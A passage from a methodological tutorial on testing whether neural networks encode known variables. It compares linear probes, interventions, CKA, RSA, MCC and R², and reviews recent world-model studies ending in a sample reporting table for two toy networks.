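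The regression from variables to activations gives the direction in which to shift the activations. In B, changing size from −1 to +1 adds 2 to the second unit and nothing to the first. The experimenter takes the activations for an image of a small shape, adds 2 to the second unit, and runs the rest of the network. Outputs that depend on size should change to those for a large shape, and outputs that depend only on position should stay the same. Lampinen and colleagues used this kind of test to show that their networks relied on a weakly encoded feature. Shifting the activations equally far in random directions gives a baseline, since any large shift may disturb the output.

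A probe's weights can point in a different direction from the one in which the activations move when the variable changes. In a layer with the units z1 + u and u, the probe for z1 subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. But changing z1 in the image affects only the first unit. Moving the activations along the probe's weights would also lower the second unit, which a later layer would process as a change in the background.

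A network may still use a variable even if an intervention on it has no effect. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a transformer may read the same information at several layers, so an effective intervention may have to change it at all of them.

### Criteria for a world model

Li and colleagues also propose criteria for saying that a network has a world model. There must be a simple function, of a kind chosen in advance, that turns the activations into a simplified state of the world. For a claim of linear recovery, that function is a weighted sum and the state is Z. They then add conditions that rule out trivial cases:

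- The model is *learned* if no comparably simple function of the raw input gives the same state.
- It is *emergent* if no comparably simple function of the output gives it either.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, so that changing it has a predictable effect.
- It is *local* if it works only for some states of the world.

The condition on the input matters because a probe may succeed only because the input already contains the information it recovers. For example, under mild assumptions, the full state of an n-dimensional system can be reconstructed from 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity. A network that receives such readings could pass this information along without computing anything. The condition on the output excludes the network that Vakalis trained to predict four coordinates, since a network trained to predict them is expected to represent them.

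A layer can recover the ground truth without meeting these extra conditions, so a paper should say which of them it tested. The criteria also leave out how actions change the world, which many people would expect a world model to represent.

### What recent studies report

Causal representation learning tries to recover from raw data the variables that produced it. Experiments in this field often use simulated variables, and the usual measures of recovery are MCC and R². *Who Guards the Guardians?* reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on this field and a neighbouring one. MCC was the main measure in 25 of them and R² in nine.

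The better studies choose a measure that matches the kind of recovery their theory guarantees. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, model how cells respond to genetic changes. They prove that the variables affected by the changes can be recovered individually, and the unaffected ones only up to a linear map. In simulations, a training term that separates the two groups raised MCC for the affected variables from 0.81 to 0.86, and R² for the unaffected ones from 0.66 to 0.97. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) also use MCC for single variables and R² for groups.

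Testing each variable separately also shows which ones are missing, whereas a single index over all of them does not. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied linear probes to a world model for a simulated robot that stacks cubes. The model had recovered the position and orientation of the cubes and the gripper, but not the size of the cubes or whether the gripper was open.

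Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, combined probes with interventions on two learned simulators of Atari games. In Breakout, linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 for one simulator and 0.81 for the other. On raw pixels and on an untrained model, the same probe did worse than guessing the average position (R² of −1.31 and −1.21). But linear probes on raw pixels predicted the paddle's position and the score with an R² above 0.998, so by Li and colleagues' criteria, only the ball's position is a candidate for something the simulators learned.

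Zhang then moved one simulator's activations along the probes' weights. The further the activations moved, the more the simulator's predictions changed (r = 0.97 for the ball), and the effect was about 16 times larger for the paddle than for the ball. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the simulator uses the variables the probes decode, because the experiment didn't test whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. Moving the activations further in an arbitrary direction might also change the predictions more.

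Models that perform well still need such tests. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined three kinds of world model on simple control tasks. Each model predicted its own internal state several steps ahead under recorded actions, and they computed the R² between that prediction and the state the model inferred from the real observations. They call this R² latent rollout consistency.

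Reward and consistency need to be measured separately, because a model can score high on one and low on the other. On the task of swinging up a pole on a moving cart, a version of the model TD-MPC2 that received one image plus the true velocities earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 earned by a version that received the full true state. But the image-and-velocity version's consistency after 30 steps was only 5%. With the same kind of input, a second model, LeWM, had a consistency of 94% but a reward of 195.

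Probes can also miss errors in how a network predicts change. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept a perfect copy of the true state but added noise to the rule for predicting the next one, probes still had an R² of 1 while the reward fell. An experimenter who claims that a network models how its environment changes therefore has to test the network's predictions as well as its representation. High consistency alone is not enough, because an internal state that hardly varies is easy to predict.

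Their probes also showed that the models encoded positions more accurately than velocities. In another experiment, they scrambled the true state with an invertible function before giving it to LeWM. The model solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three, even though the scrambling removed no information. Mutual information alone is therefore a weak test.

### What an index still adds

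With CKA and RSA, the experimenter can score every layer at every training checkpoint without fitting a probe, choosing a penalty or holding out inputs. This is useful when there are many variables. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated scenes with between 3 and 129 known variables. For 129 variables, 12 layers and 100 checkpoints, testing each variable separately would produce 154,800 values of R², whereas an index would produce 1,200 scores.

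A sudden change in those scores suggests where to run the regressions. But a flat curve does not rule out a change in the representation, because CKA would barely move if training turned C into B.

An index can also point to content outside the ground truth. D's CKA of 0.16, alongside R² values of 1, suggests that something else dominates the layer. The regression from variables to activations shows this more clearly, but it can't show whether two networks share the extra content. To test that, the experimenter can subtract from each layer everything that position and size predict, then compute the CKA between the residuals. For C and D the result is 1, because only the background is left in both. This method works even if nobody recorded the background.

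Similarity indices allow comparisons across layers and networks of different widths. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes CCA and CKA as a coarse view of how much representations overlap, which does not identify the features they share. When the variables are designed, direct tests can supply much of that detail. If the claim is about geometry, CKA or RSA is itself the direct test.

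### A model write-up

A reader should be able to recompute each score and see which evidence supports the verdict. The table reports B and C this way. It assumes 1,000 images, 800 for fitting the regressions and 200 for testing them, with all eight combinations equally frequent in both sets. For the intervention, it also assumes that each network has an output layer trained to predict position and size from these activations.

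| | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Linear recovery of position and size | The same |
| Index and version | Linear CKA; mean squared CCA, no truncation, divided by 2; ground-truth columns with variance 1 | The same |
| Inputs and units | 1,000 images, 125 per combination; 2 units | The same |
| Index scores | CKA 0.714; CCA 1 | CKA 0.707; CCA 0.5 |
| Chance scores, shuffled pairing | CKA 0.001; CCA 0.002 | The same |
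| R² on held-out images | Position 1, size 1 | Position 1, size 0 |
| Check: sources of variance | Position 99%, size 1% | Position 99%, background 1% |
| Check: CKA without size | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Check: extreme inputs | None; each image has 0.1% of the squared activation | The same |
| Check: links between variables | Position, size and background uncorrelated | The same |
| Check: a different code | R² for z1·z2 is 0 | R² for z1·z2 is 0 |
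| Direct test: MCC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Direct test: intervention | Adding 2 to the second unit changes the reported size from small to large and leaves the reported position alone | No direction to move along; changing only the size in an image leaves the activations unchanged |
| Verdict | Linear recovery of both variables, but not of their geometry; the output uses size | Linear recovery of position only; no information about size |

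For a trained network, the experimenter should also say how they chose the layer, give the same scores for an untrained network and for the raw input, and show the spread over several training runs. If the conclusion depends on a threshold for the index, the report should include that threshold's error rates on planted codes. *Who Guards the Guardians?* recommends reporting a chance score for every measure, including MCC and R², computed from a random representation with the same numbers of units and inputs.
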